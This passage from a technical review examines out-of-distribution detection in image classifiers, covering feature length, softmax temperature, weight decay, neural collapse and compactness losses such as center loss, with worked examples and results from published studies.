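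They explain this by writing the cosine as a fraction with the feature's length in the denominator. They compare it with another fraction, whose denominator is the probability that the input is ID, and conclude that the two denominators are proportional. But two proportional fractions can have quite different denominators, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Cosine softmax doesn't constrain the lengths at all, since multiplying each image's feature by a different positive number changes neither the cosines nor the loss.

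The difference in length must therefore come from the network and how it learns. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues) suggests that the ReLU outputs are larger when an image contains patterns that the network knows from training. The gradient may also contribute. Since the loss doesn't depend on a feature's length, the gradient of the loss is at right angles to the feature. If we could move the feature directly, a small step along the gradient would lengthen the feature slightly, by Pythagoras' theorem. Only training images receive such steps, although real updates change the weights and so affect other images too.

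T2FNorm normalises features during training and when predicting the class, but not when computing the OOD score. In a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, the average feature length before normalisation was 0.90 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images. With ordinary cross-entropy, the averages were 6.16 and 5.43.

A short feature makes the logits small and the probabilities more even. Suppose that, ignoring biases, two features would each have a top logit 6 higher than the other nine if normalised to length 1. Without normalisation, a feature of length 0.90 has a gap of 5.4 and a top probability of 96%, while one of length 0.15 has a gap of 0.9 and a top probability of 21%. Normalising them gives both a top probability of 98%.

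T2FNorm normalises features during training but not during scoring. With MSP as the score, it lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 53.4% to 19.7%, but normalising the features during scoring too raised it to 48.66%. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 78.9% to 68.2%. Accuracy rose from 94.79% to 94.94% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 77.02% to 76.42% on CIFAR-100.

Noh and colleagues instead keep the length as a separate signal and combine it with a distance. Their score is the product of the Mahalanobis distances from several layers, divided by the length of the final feature:

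$$S(x) = \frac{\prod_B D_B(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Here D_B is the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the input's features in block B of the network to a class mean. The distance for the last block uses normalised features, a step that Mahalanobis++ later applied to ordinary classifiers.

For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 9.0%, compared with 25.0% for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. On SVHN the two detectors were nearly equal, at 17.6% and 17.5%, and about 86% of the reduction in the average came from the cropped versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet. Techapanurak and colleagues had found that the cropped images in the collection published with ODIN have a two-pixel black frame, which they removed for their main tests. If Noh and colleagues used the original files, the frame may have affected their result.

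Length is also less informative on larger images. Kobayashi tested an ImageNet classifier, trained at s = 10, on photographs of food, after excluding ImageNet's own food classes. The largest cosine distinguished the food photographs from correctly classified ImageNet images with an average precision of 0.901, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.838 for the length of the feature.

### Choosing the temperature

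The scale, which is the inverse of the temperature, determines how close a feature has to be to its class's weight vector before training stops moving it closer. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and a feature is 74 degrees from the weight vector of its own class and at right angles to the others. With a scale of 60, its loss is about 0.0001, so training hardly moves it. With a scale of 10, the loss is 4.2 and training moves it strongly. But a scale that is too small prevents the network from becoming confident. With a scale of 5, even a feature exactly on its own weight vector gets a probability of only 13%.

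Kobayashi measured these effects in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the average angle between an image and its class's weight vector, the average precision of the largest logit on the food photographs, and the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features to recognise 200 bird species.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Angle | Average precision, food | Bird accuracy |
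|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 77.12% | 65.2° | 0.867 | 69.05% |
| Cosine, scale 10 | 77.09% | 31.0° | 0.901 | 47.13% |
| Cosine, scale 60 | 76.88% | 74.3° | 0.886 | 75.63% |

The smaller scale gave tighter classes and better detection, but the features lost much of the detail needed to tell birds apart. The larger scale kept more information that isn't needed to predict the ImageNet labels. At a scale of 60, features lay on average 35 degrees outside the space spanned by the weight vectors, compared with 7.5 degrees for ordinary softmax. At 35 degrees, roughly a third of a feature's squared length is in directions the classifier doesn't use.

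Learning the scale by gradient descent doesn't solve the problem, because once most training images are classified correctly, the network can lower the loss by raising the scale without improving the features. In Kobayashi's experiment, the learned scale grew to 120.8 and accuracy was 75.51%. He instead sets the scale for each image to bring the probability-weighted average of the class weight vectors as close as possible to the image's feature. This gave an average scale of 12.8 and an accuracy of 77.27%.

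Most of the detection methods use a similar fixed scale. CIDER and T2FNorm use 10, and Noh and colleagues use 10 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100. T2FNorm works about equally well for scales from 1 to 20, but both accuracy and detection get much worse far enough outside that range. Within the workable range, classification accuracy doesn't reliably show which scale is best for detection. On ImageNet, accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between scales of 10 and 60, although the features were very different. Finding the best scale for detection may therefore require examples of outliers.

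## The case that cross-entropy training already supplies a geometry

Cross-entropy does not determine how the feature space is stretched, but training also involves weight decay, which penalises large weights, and an optimiser, which changes the weights in small steps from a random start. Both affect the stretching, and if together they lead most networks to much the same arrangement of features, a detector can use the distances as they are, and there is less reason to change the loss.

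### Weight decay and the stretch

Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Suppose the encoder ends in a linear layer with matrix V. Stretching the feature space by A replaces V with AV and each class weight vector w_c with A⁻ᵀw_c, so the penalty on these two layers becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert AV\rVert_F^2 + \sum_c \lVert A^{-\top}w_c\rVert^2\right)$$

where ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The logits don't depend on A, but the penalty does. Making A larger raises the first term and lowers the second, so the minimum lies somewhere in between.

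The two-class example shows how strong this preference can be. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the penalty apply to the class means, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), instead of to V. The weight vectors are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). After the stretch diag(a, 1), the squared lengths of the means and weight vectors add up to 2a² + 8/a².

| a | Class means | Weight vectors | Sum of squared lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
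| 0.1 | (±0.1, 0) | (±20, 0) | 800.02 |
| 1 | (±1, 0) | (±2, 0) | 10 |
| √2 | (±1.41, 0) | (±1.41, 0) | 8 |
| 10 | (±10, 0) | (±0.2, 0) | 200.08 |

With λ = 0.0005, a common setting, the penalty is 0.200 for a = 0.1 and 0.002 for a = √2. The cross-entropy at the class means is 0.018 in every row. Weight decay therefore determines a, which cross-entropy alone does not, and at the minimum the class means and weight vectors coincide.

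Rotations and reflections leave the penalty unchanged, but they also preserve distances. If the encoder ends in a ReLU layer, which can absorb only rescaling and reordering, the penalty also fixes the scale of each entry. The penalty is lowest when the squared weights leading into the entry have the same sum as those leading out.

The penalty has to apply to both the features and the class weight vectors. If it applied only to the class weight vectors, the total in the example would be 8/a², which keeps falling as a grows. Xu and Liu allow for a penalty on the weight vectors alone in their proof that the spread within classes can be arbitrarily large at the same loss. As they point out, their result doesn't contradict theorems in which the features are penalised too.

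### Gradient descent and the choice of coordinates

Stretching a network's features also changes how the optimiser trains it, even without weight decay. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this to argue against similarity measures that are unchanged by invertible linear maps.

The original and stretched networks start with identical probabilities but differ after one step of gradient descent on the last layer. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to one logit, for an image with feature u, and let η be the step size. The step changes the same logit of an image with feature v by −ηg(u · v) in the original network and by −ηg(Au · Av) in the stretched one. For u = v = (1, 0) and A = diag(0.1, 1), the change is 100 times smaller in the stretched network. A step that moved the features directly would have 100 times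 more effect on the logits there, because the weight vectors are ten times as long.

Kornblith and colleagues note that even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, or if the data don't determine all the parameters, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. Applying a fixed rotation to the inputs has no such effect, as long as the distribution of starting weights is the same in every direction.

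They also have a practical objection to ignoring linear maps. If a layer has at least as many entries as there are images, an invertible map can generally turn one network's features for those images into any other network's. A measure unaffected by such maps would then give every pair of these networks the same similarity score.

As evidence that training produces consistent distances, Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained from different random starts, using CIFAR-10 test images. The directions of greatest variation in an intermediate layer looked similar in both. Euclidean distances depend mainly on these directions, so the distances were similar too. But in the two-dimensional networks that Nielsen and colleagues trained, clusters had different neighbours from run to run. Width may explain the difference, since both papers found more similar features in wider networks.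 Kornblith and colleagues made their comparison using only ID images, however.

### Neural collapse

The best evidence for a common geometry comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, with the same number of images per class. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, so that it could continue after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. They found four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

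1. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible. The cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1) for C classes.
3. The weight vector of each class points in the same direction as its class mean, and the ratio of their lengths is the same for every class.
4. The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance.

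With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle centred on the overall mean. If the overall mean is at the origin, the corners can be drawn at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every training image sits on the corner of its class, and each class's weight vector points from the centre towards that corner. The boundaries between classes run outwards from the centre through the midpoints of the sides, so every point in the plane belongs to the class of its nearest corner.

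The stretch diag(0.1, 1) would flatten this triangle, leaving two sides about half as long as the third. Cross-entropy allows this, but neural collapse predicts that training will produce an equilateral triangle. For ten classes, the predicted angle between means is 96.4 degrees, which CIDER's dispersion loss also favours. Ordinary training may therefore approach this arrangement without a dispersion loss.

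Papyan and colleagues measured the first three tendencies on training images. They measured the fourth on test images, where the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed less as training continued.

The evidence for the first tendency is weaker than its name suggests. The measure used as evidence divides the spread within classes by the spread of the class means, and counts only the directions in which those means differ. It would therefore exclude the growing spread that Xu and Liu found in other directions in their ResNet-50. Euclidean distance includes those directions, so for a detector that uses it, the classes may be much more spread out than the measure suggests.

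### What the theorems assume

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two tendencies imply the other two. One version of their proof uses squared error. Another uses cross-entropy and relies on an earlier result that gradient descent leads to the linear classifier with the largest margin. Both versions assume the features have already collapsed, so neither explains why they collapse.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, derive all the tendencies from a simplified model. They drop the encoder and treat each training image's feature as a free parameter, which they justify on the grounds that a large enough network could produce almost any set of features. The loss is cross-entropy plus penalties on the squared lengths of the weights and features. If the classes are the same size and the feature has at least as many entries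 as there are classes, the only global minima are the equilateral triangle and its higher-dimensional counterparts, up to scale and rotation.

The first tendency has a short proof in this model. With the weights fixed, the loss of an image is a convex function of its feature, so the average loss of a class is at least as high as the loss at its mean feature. Moving all the features of a class to their mean therefore can't raise the cross-entropy. It also lowers the feature penalty unless they were already identical, because the average squared length of the features is the squared length of their mean plus their spread. At the minimum, all the features of a class must therefore be identical. The proof depends on the feature penalty, which is absent from Xu and Liu's result.

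Zhu and colleagues also show that their model has no other local minima. Every other point where the gradient vanishes has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so an optimiser that can escape such points reaches the collapsed arrangement. In their experiments, practical networks reached it with several optimisers. They conclude that neural collapse depends more on the loss and on having enough parameters than on the optimiser.

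A practical test supports this. Fixing the last layer of a ResNet-18 to the predicted arrangement from the start and reducing the feature dimension to the number of classes saved over 20% of memory without making the network generalise worse. *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) gives the corresponding theorem for this dimension, with the weight vectors again determined up to scale and rotation.

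### Detectors built on neural collapse

With three classes, collapsed training features lie in a plane even if the feature space has 512 dimensions. *NECO* (Ben Ammar and colleagues, 2023) scores an input by how much of its feature's length lies in the main directions of the training features. A small share suggests that the input is OOD. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) uses the third tendency. Its detector subtracts the overall mean from a feature and measures how closely the result aligns with the weight vector of the predicted class. It also uses the feature's length, because OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin. MahaVar's idealised case also relies on class means being equally far apart.

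The triangle shows why the choice of score matters. Add a third dimension, at right angles to the paper, and compare three features:

| Feature | Share of length in the plane | Angle to nearest class mean | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class mean, (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 0° | 0 |
| Midway between two means, (0.25, 0.43, 0) | 100% | 60° | 0.87 |
| Outside the plane, (0, 0, 1) | 0% | 90° | 1.41 |

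All three scores detect the last feature. The share of length in the plane can't distinguish the middle feature from a class mean, but the angle and the distance can. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *BootOOD* with methods that rely on OOD features being at right angles to the class means. They argue that near-OOD images may well fall between the classes.

BootOOD therefore creates artificial outliers by mixing the features of two images from different classes. In the triangle, a point midway between two corners is half as far from the centre as the corners are. With ten classes, it is two thirds as far. The method first trains an ordinary classifier until it approaches neural collapse, then records the overall mean and the average distance of ID features from it. In the second phase, it uses an additional output layer to train the encoder to place the mixed features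 closer to the overall mean than this average. Another loss term turns them away from the class weight vectors.

Detection does not use the additional layer. A standard score, such as MSP or the feature's length, uses the features reshaped by this second phase. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. These results make neural collapse a useful starting point, but they also suggest that the geometry from ordinary training could be improved for near-OOD images.

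### Cross-entropy as a pairwise loss

A different argument for cross-entropy links it to metric learning. Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020) set out to show in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning* that cross-entropy is an upper bound on a pairwise loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes features of different classes apart. Minimising cross-entropy would then approximately minimise the pairwise loss too, without searching for informative pairs.

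Leaving out the biases, and writing f_i for the feature of image i and n for the number of images, they split the loss in two and add and subtract the same penalty:

$$L = \underbrace{-\frac1n\sum_i w_{y_i}\cdot f_i + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2}_{L_1} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\log\sum_c e^{w_c\cdot f_i} - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_c\lVert w_c\rVert^2}_{L_2}$$

With equal class sizes, L₁ is lowest when every w_c is the same multiple of its class mean. Substituting these weights gives

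$$L_1 \ge -\frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_i\sum_{j:\,y_j=y_i} f_i\cdot f_j$$

which is low when features of the same class have large inner products. For features of length one, large inner products mean short distances. To bound L₂, they substitute averages of all the features, weighted by the predicted probability of each class. The result contains terms that push features apart.

The step for L₂ has a gap because it requires L₂ to have a minimum, and L₂ can fall without limit. Adding the same vector t to every w_c changes the logarithm only linearly in t, while the subtracted penalty grows quadratically. The claimed bound can also fail. Suppose two images from different classes both have the one-dimensional feature 1, and the classifier gives both a 90% probability of belonging to the first class. The cross-entropy is then 1.20, but the formula gives a pairwise loss of 2.67.

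Boudiaf and colleagues describe the link as approximate, since the best weights for L₁ and L₂ become similar only as the predictions approach the labels. But at that stage the pairwise loss can be undefined, because it divides by β, which can be zero. They set β to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the features and predictions, and this eigenvalue is zero if the features don't span every dimension. For example, ten fully collapsed classes in a 512-dimensional space span at most ten dimensions.

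Their second argument uses mutual information, which measures how much the features Z reveal about the labels Y. With H for entropy, there are two ways to write it:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z) = H(Z)-H(Z\mid Y)$$

Minimising cross-entropy lowers H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the label given the feature. Since H(Y) is fixed, this raises the mutual information between feature and label, which can also be written as H(Z) − H(Z | Y). This second form suggests that training spreads out the features as a whole while making each class compact. However, stretching the features by an invertible matrix A adds log|det A| to both H(Z) and H(Z | Y), which leaves mutual information unchanged. Cross-entropy is also unaffected by stretching, so the argument can't show that either quantity fixes distances.

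The experiments are more persuasive. Boudiaf and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and tested it on image retrieval, where the network has to find images of the same class as a given image. On a dataset of bird species, the nearest image belonged to the right class 69.2% of the time by cosine and 67.6% by Euclidean distance, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 65.9%. On a dataset of clothing, cross-entropy reached 90.6% with either distance, compared with 89.7% for the best earlier method.

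The bird species in the test set were absent from fine-tuning, so the learned distances were useful for new classes. This supports the case for cross-entropy, although the network had seen many other images during pretraining on ImageNet. However, detecting OOD inputs by distance requires them to lie far from the training classes, and a network can group photographs of one new species together while placing the whole group next to a familiar species.

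### Temperature and the quality of distances

The geometry also depends on training settings. *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) studies the softmax temperature, using normalised features and weight vectors. As in the cosine softmax of the previous section, a lower temperature means a larger scale s on the logits.

Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one image's cosine with its own class is 0.5 higher than with the other class, so the network classifies it correctly. A second image's cosine with its own class is 0.5 lower, so the network misclassifies it. The gradient on the second image's logits is about seven times as large as on the first's at a scale of 4, and about 3,000 times as large at a scale of 16. A large scale therefore concentrates training on errors, which helps explain the loose classes that Kobayashi found at a scale of 60. A very small scale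 makes learning inefficient because all images get similar gradients. In an ordinary classifier, features can become very long, which has the same effect as a large scale.

Their remedy is to train at a scale of 16 and then fine-tune at 4. They tested it with 64-dimensional features by retrieving photographs of car models absent from training. The table shows how often the nearest image was of the same car model. All rows except the first use batch-normalised features and weight vectors of length one.

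| Training | Correct nearest image |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 60.8% |
| Scale 4 | 67.4% |
| Scale 8 | 68.7% |
| Scale 16 | 71.1% |
| Scale 32 | 69.5% |
| Scale 64 | 62.5% |
| Scale 16, then 4 | 74.0% |

All these networks used softmax cross-entropy, yet their results differ by up to 13 percentage points. Cross-entropy can produce good distances for retrieval, but the version without normalisation, which most post-hoc detectors start from, did worst.

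### A geometry chosen by the penalty

Even if training always reached the same arrangement, its distances might not be the right ones for a detector. The triangle is equilateral because weight decay penalises every coordinate equally. If we instead penalised the first coordinate 100 times as much in the class weight vectors and 100 times less in the features, the minimum would be the same triangle stretched tenfold in the first coordinate, with the same predictions and cross-entropy.

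*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies a related problem for cosine similarity in linear models that recommend items to users. If X records which users chose which items, the model predicts XPQᵀ, where P and Q are learned matrices with one row per item. When the penalty is on the product PQᵀ, multiplying the columns of P by any positive numbers and dividing the columns of Q by the same numbers changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, but it can change the cosines between the rows of Q. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but multiplying the first column by 10 raises it to 0.98. In one case, some choice of these numbers makes every item similar only to itself.

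Penalising the two factors separately removes this freedom, much as weight decay does in a classifier. The cosines are then unique, but the form of the penalty determines them, and Steck and colleagues caution against assuming that they measure meaningful similarity. Their results are for linear models and don't prove that cosines in a deep classifier are useless. The good results of nearest-neighbour detectors show that feature-space distances are often useful after ordinary training, but this is an empirical finding and may depend on the network and the training recipe.

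### From training images to new ones

Neural collapse describes the features of training images, and even ID test images need not show the same pattern. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not carry over to the test set for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In several of the paper's settings, networks with more collapse on the training images did worse on test images or on new tasks.

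The theorems don't cover OOD images. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, features are free parameters attached to training images, so an image outside the training set has no feature. A real encoder does assign it one, but the training loss doesn't depend on where that feature falls. Two networks with the same weight penalty could place all CIFAR-10 training images on the same ten class means but map a picture of an apple to different points. One might map it to the overall mean, where a distance-based detector would flag it, and the other might map it exactly onto the mean for automobiles. Both networks would have the same training loss and the same degree of neural collapse.

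## Whether tighter classes make outliers easier to detect

When the images of each class gather closely around their mean, most of the feature space is empty. Many metric-learning methods assume that this helps detection, because an outlier should land in the empty part. However, the outlier's position depends on the encoder, and a loss computed only on ID images does not determine where the encoder places outliers.

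Suppose a class has a standard deviation of σ along some direction in feature space, and an outlier lies a distance δ from the class mean in that direction. Its Mahalanobis distance is δ/σ. If further training multiplies the spread of the class by a and the displacement of the outlier by b, the new distance is

$$\frac{b\,\delta}{a\,\sigma}$$

so the outlier becomes easier to detect only if b is larger than a. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 1, the distance is 5. If the spread halves and the outlier stays where it is, the distance rises to 10. If both halve, it remains 5. If the spread halves but the outlier moves to within 0.2 of the mean, it falls to 2. Measuring compactness on training images gives a, but not b.

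### Center loss

The most direct way to make classes compact is center loss, which Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*. It adds the squared distance between each feature and the centre of its class to the softmax loss:

$$L = L_{\text{softmax}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert f(x_i)-c_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

Here c_y is the centre of class y, and λ is the weight of the new term. After each batch, every centre moves part of the way towards the features of its class. Unlike the contrastive and triplet losses, center loss doesn't require a search for informative pairs or triplets.

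The new term would be zero if the encoder mapped every image to the same point, so the softmax loss is still needed to keep the classes apart. As Macêdo and colleagues point out, the combined loss therefore keeps the linear layer and its drawbacks, and isn't isotropic in their sense.

Center loss also doesn't always make classes compact relative to the gaps between them. If we multiply all features by 0.1 and all weight vectors by 10, the softmax loss stays the same and the center term falls by a factor of 100, but the gaps between classes shrink in the same proportion as the classes themselves. Only weight decay discourages this rescaling, because it penalises longer weight vectors.

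The softmax loss does not counteract center loss in the many directions that the last layer ignores, so center loss pushes the spread in those directions towards zero. In the two-class example, dividing the second coordinate of every feature by 10 reduces that coordinate's contribution to the center loss by a factor of 100 without changing the weight vectors or any probability.

### Three comparisons

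Macêdo and colleagues changed the training only by adding center loss to the softmax loss. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared a detector trained with center loss to one trained without it. *CASE* (Feng, Jin and Wang, 2024) replaced the softmax loss with one designed for compact and well-separated classes. The table gives their AUROCs, averaged over each study's OOD datasets.

| Study | Network and training data | Without the compactness loss | With it |
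|---|---|---|---|
| Macêdo and colleagues | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 79.5% |
| | DenseNet, SVHN | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| | ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| | ResNet-34, SVHN | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Ray | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Feng and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 96.1% |
| | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 88.7% |

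In tests by Macêdo and colleagues, center loss raised AUROC in two of six settings and lowered it slightly in the other four. It improved FPR95 in five of the six, by as much as 8.0 percentage points for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. When they added center loss to IsoMax instead, AUROC rose slightly in four settings but fell from 98.0% to 96.1% for the ResNet trained on SVHN.

These differences are hard to interpret because the baseline is unstable. For the ResNet trained on SVHN, the softmax baseline averages 94.7% AUROC in this comparison but 88.2% elsewhere in the same paper. That gap is larger than any change in AUROC due to center loss. Macêdo and colleagues also chose λ using OOD data, which favours center loss. They scored inputs by the entropy of the class probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test whether compact classes help a detector that measures distances in feature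 space.

Ray's detector does use such distances. It takes features from two stages of a ResNet-18, normalises them and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A small additional network combines this distance with the highest cosine similarity and the entropy. Removing center loss raised the average AUROC by 1.2 percentage points but lowered classification accuracy from 93.40% to 93.11%.

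This comparison uses a single run of each version. Ray also trained the version with center loss five times, and its average AUROC had a mean of 93.4% across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. The best of the five reached 94.5%, just below the single run without center loss. The result on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. The additional network had trained on the other two types of test data, SVHN images and random noise, but not on CIFAR-100. The run without center loss reached 90.8% on CIFAR-100, while the five runs with it averaged 89.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Center loss probably did some harm in this detector, but one run without it isn't enough to estimate how much.

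Ray offers two explanations but tests neither. One is that center loss compresses the space between classes. His measurements don't support this, because the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5.

The other explanation is that the covariance matrix becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that its variances differ so much that inverting it is unreliable. This is plausible because the detector adds 0.00001 to every variance before inverting the matrix. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 in some direction and an outlier is 1 unit from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 5. If the encoder shrinks this direction by a factor of 100, the outlier is 0.01 units from the mean and the variance is 0.000004, so the addition reduces the Mahalanobis distance from 5 to 2.7. If the direction shrinks by another factor of 10, the distance falls to 0.3.

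The large gains in *CASE* come from a comparison that changes much more than compactness. Feng and colleagues normalise the features and class centres, then use the negative squared distances between them, divided by a learned number s, as logits. Because the vectors have length one, this compactness loss is a cosine softmax with a scale of 2/s. They add a second loss that pushes the class centres apart. On CIFAR-100, the compactness loss alone reached an AUROC of 87.7%, so it accounts for most of the gain. But it is a complete classification loss, and its effect includes the effects of normalisation and the learned scale.

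The softmax network in this comparison was also weak, misclassifying 30.5% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 25.4% for CASE and about 22% for the ResNet-34 that Noh and colleagues trained with the ordinary loss. Some of the improvement in detection may therefore come from CASE being a better classifier. On CIFAR-10, CASE did slightly worse than Generalized ODIN, an earlier method that divides each logit by a learned number and reached an AUROC of 96.8%.

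Of the three studies, only the two on center loss come close to varying compactness alone. Each compares the same network and score with and without one extra loss term. The effects they report are small and differ in sign, so they don't support the assumption that tighter classes reliably improve detection.

### Evidence from neural collapse

Other studies use neural collapse, the extreme form of compactness, and their results are more favourable to tight classes. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) report that layers with stronger collapse detect outliers better but transfer less well to new tasks. To try to get both benefits in one network, they use an entropy term to keep the encoder's features spread out and add a component with a fixed, equally spaced arrangement of classes, which produces collapsed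 features for detection. However, comparing layers doesn't isolate the effect of compactness, because a deeper layer also computes different features.

*Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) reports that collapse began earlier and detection improved when the features of a ResNet were normalised during training. Ray describes this result accurately, but *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites it as evidence that collapse harms detection and that normalisation partly repairs the damage. Even so, the study doesn't show that collapse caused the improvement, because normalisation also removes differences in feature length, and Mahalanobis++ showed that removing them can help without any retraining.

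Kobayashi's experiment with the softmax scale comes closer to a controlled test. Detection improved slightly as the classes tightened, but the features also lost detail that distinguishes bird species. An outlier might differ from the training classes only in such details.

### What classification doesn't need

Yang and colleagues examine this problem in classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides of tissue. All the slides are stained the same way and imaged with the same type of microscope, so these properties don't help to distinguish one tissue from another, and a network can classify every slide correctly without using them. But these properties make a slide look different from a satellite image, so a network that doesn't use them may not detect the difference.

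They illustrate this with a linear model. Each input is x = ya + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction in which the classes differ, and s is variation that is independent of the class. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix A, and a weight vector w turns the result into a logit. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot Ax}\right)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert A\rVert_F^2\right)$$

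Any part of A that acts on directions orthogonal to a increases the penalty without helping to predict the label. The best encoder therefore maps those directions to zero. If an outlier differs from an ID input only by a vector δ orthogonal to a, then Aδ = 0, and the two inputs have the same feature.

The argument needs one more condition, which Yang and colleagues don't state. It is valid if the variation at right angles to a averages zero for every value of the variation along a. It fails, for example, when a = (1, 0) and s = (n, n), where n is random noise. The second coordinate is then independent of the class, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise and leaves exactly y, so an encoder that ignored the second coordinate would classify less accurately.

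To see how far this goes in practice, they trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets and measured the effective rank of the features. If p_i is the share of the total variance along the i-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix, the effective rank is

$$r = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction, and 10 if it is divided equally among ten. The features had 2,048 dimensions, but on six of the eight datasets the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were the datasets of rock and waste photographs, where it was about 62 and 13 times the number of classes. Yang and colleagues attribute these higher ranks to the wide variation among images of the same class.

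Their remedy is teacher-guided training, which uses a fixed, pretrained DINOv2 network as the teacher. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's feature and removes the directions in which the class means differ. The network being trained learns to classify the image with cross-entropy and to predict the direction of what remains of the teacher's feature. After training, the method discards the layer that makes this prediction, so it doesn't slow down detection.

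They tested detection on images from other domains, such as house numbers, and on classes from the same domain that they had left out of training. These are the AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the eight datasets:

| Network | Training | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 91.2% | 72.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised contrastive | 85.9% | 60.2% |
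| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy with teacher | 95.6% | 77.6% |
| DINOv2 | Fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 91.4% | 72.7% |
| DINOv2 | Fine-tuned with teacher | 92.0% | 74.0% |
| DINOv2 | No fine-tuning | 99.6% | 62.3% |

In the DINOv2 rows, fine-tuning the network on the class labels lowered its AUROC on other domains by 8.3 percentage points but raised it by 10.4 points on new classes from the same domain. The effective rank also fell. We would expect these changes if training on labels suppresses directions that distinguish domains and strengthens those that distinguish classes.

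With the ResNet-50, the teacher made the features less concentrated and improved both kinds of detection. The features' effective rank rose in 39 of 40 training runs across all datasets, for example from 4.5 to 47.0 on yoga poses. This is evidence against the idea that concentrating features in a few directions is good in itself. However, the teacher had been trained on far more varied images than the student, and the information it passed on may have helped more than the added spread. Training with an equally large spread that carries no such information would separate the two effects.

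### Suppressed directions can still carry a signal

Ordinary training may weaken these directions without erasing them. On the six datasets with the lowest effective rank, Yang and colleagues split each feature into its part along the main directions of variation and the remainder. In 28 of 30 cross-entropy runs, the remainder was larger on average for OOD images than for ID images. This conflicts with their explanation of why the Mahalanobis distance fails, which assumes that the remainder is negligible for both.

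*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of this signal without retraining. Its detector, D-KNN, also separates the main directions from the rest and calculates a nearest-neighbour distance in each part. It subtracts each distance's mean on ID data, divides by the standard deviation on the same data, and adds the two results with adjustable weights, so small differences in the suppressed directions count for more.

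For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, amplifying the suppressed directions lowered FPR95 on handwritten digits from 31.3% to 2.3%, although MSP also detected digits easily, with an FPR95 of 2.8%. Averaged over seven OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 36.8% to 26.7%, so the suppressed directions must have contained useful information. On ImageNet, average FPR95 fell less, from 57.1% to 54.6%. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool classifiers, AUROC fell from 84.0% to 79.1%, so amplifying weak directions can also amplify variation that doesn't help detection.

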